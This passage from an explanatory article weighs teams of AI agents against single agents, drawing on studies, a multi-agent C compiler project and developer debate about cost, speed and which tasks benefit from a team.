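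A model that no longer needs a team for one benchmark may still benefit from one on harder work. Gao and colleagues found that a team kept its advantage on AIME, the hardest maths test in their study, although it used 11 times as many output tokens as the single agent. The phased maths prover described earlier also more than doubled the success of a much newer model on research-level problems. Neither result separates the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation, but both suggest that the benefit of teams shifts to harder tasks as models improve.

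### Larger projects

Developers most want to use teams on the largest projects, but fair tests are rarest there. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one such project, in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work, done in early 2026, took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

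The team had no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, then merged its finished code with the other agents' code. This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Some agents also had special jobs, such as removing duplicated code or writing documentation.

Progress stopped when the agents reached Linux, which they had to compile as a whole. All 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled by the agents' compiler. The same 16 agents could then work separately, looking for different bugs in different files.

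The finished compiler had serious limits. It still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all its optimisations turned off. New features often broke old ones.

The project shows that a team can finish a very large job with little supervision, but not that a team was the best way to do it, because no single agent attempted the same job with the same tests and number of tokens. One agent might have taken months but avoided the merge conflicts and repeated fixes, or it might have lost track of the code and never finished. Earlier Claude models got much less far when Carlini tested them on the project, so the model clearly mattered a great deal.

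Anthropic's game-building experiment compared ways of organising a team. Some groups were told only to form teams. Others were given a list of teams to form, such as programming, art and play-testing, or had one agent acting as chief executive. These instructions made little difference. The choice of model mattered more, and the 4.6 models' trouble merging their work, described earlier, got much worse as groups grew from 10 agents to 80. But no agent built the game alone, so the experiment can't show whether even the better-coordinated groups did better than one agent would have.

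How agents are grouped can matter even when the agents stay the same. Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams on a set of tasks called ProgramLab. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task. A developer who tests only one structure may wrongly conclude that teams don't help.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent with four or five workers outperformed a single agent. The team cost more, so the result doesn't show that it would win on an equal budget. The team was also slower. Working in parallel saves time only if the team doesn't also take on much more work. The team took about 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as the single agent when the lead agent waited for its workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when the lead agent kept working, depending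 on its instructions.

Cost figures for teams also need careful reading. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. But the developer pays for the total, which kept rising as the team grew.

### The argument among developers

Companies that build agents disagree about how often to use teams. The case for a single agent goes back at least to *Don't Sleep on Single-Agent Systems* (2024), by Graham Neubig of OpenHands, and Cognition AI's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Anthropic now gives some customers similar advice and estimates that a team typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent.

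Gao and colleagues give three reasons why the benefits of a team may not outweigh this drawback. First, one part of a task is often much harder than the rest. If the agent assigned that part can't do it, dividing up the other parts won't help. In about 80 percent of their examples, the team and the single agent either both succeeded or both failed.

Second, too much advice can make an agent perform worse. In one programming task, other agents listed so many unlikely cases to handle that the agent writing the code failed at the main job. Third, information can get lost between agents. In one maths debate, a solver found the right answer, 55. The agent summarising the discussion reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the same solver changed its answer to 28.

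The case for teams rests on different kinds of work, such as broad research and jobs that fill an agent's context, where Anthropic still favours them. Carlini points out that a single coding session can do only one thing at a time, which is a disadvantage when hundreds of tests are failing. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, specialised, coordinated agents and large numbers of uncoordinated ones performed about equally well for the tokens they used, but Anthropic predicted afterwards that the coordinated agents would eventually do better.

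A developer can use both a single agent and a team. Gao and colleagues tested systems that send some requests to a single agent and others to a team, or try one and then pass the request to the other. These systems improved accuracy by 1.1 to 12 percent. Passing on only the failures requires a way to recognise them, so this too depends on a good checker.

### Which tasks gain from a team

The best predictor of a gain is whether agents can finish parts of the task without waiting for one another. Difficulty alone is a poor predictor. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft crafting almost the same complexity score, but teams did far better than a single agent on financial analysis and far worse on Minecraft. The compiler project also shows that developers can sometimes make a task easier to divide by changing how they test it.

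A gain is also more likely when one agent can't make good use of all the information, either because there is too much of it or because privacy rules keep it apart. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can also improve accuracy when there is outside checking or when the agents' errors differ. But an outside check such as a test suite helps a single agent too, so a fair comparison gives it to both the team and the single agent.

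The number of tools is a less reliable guide. Kim and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. On the office tasks, which had 16 tools, three of the four team designs beat the single agent or scored within 6 percent of it. On the command-line tasks, which had two tools, the centralised team scored 19 percent lower than the single agent.

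The simplest way to find out is to run both on a sample of real tasks, letting the single agent use the team's whole budget for extra attempts or longer reasoning. For the conference, a team would probably be a poor choice for scheduling the talks, because each placement limits the others. It would be better suited to reading the speakers' emails and listing when each person is free, because each email can be read separately. But one agent can easily read the emails from twelve speakers, so dividing that work makes more sense for a conference with thousands.
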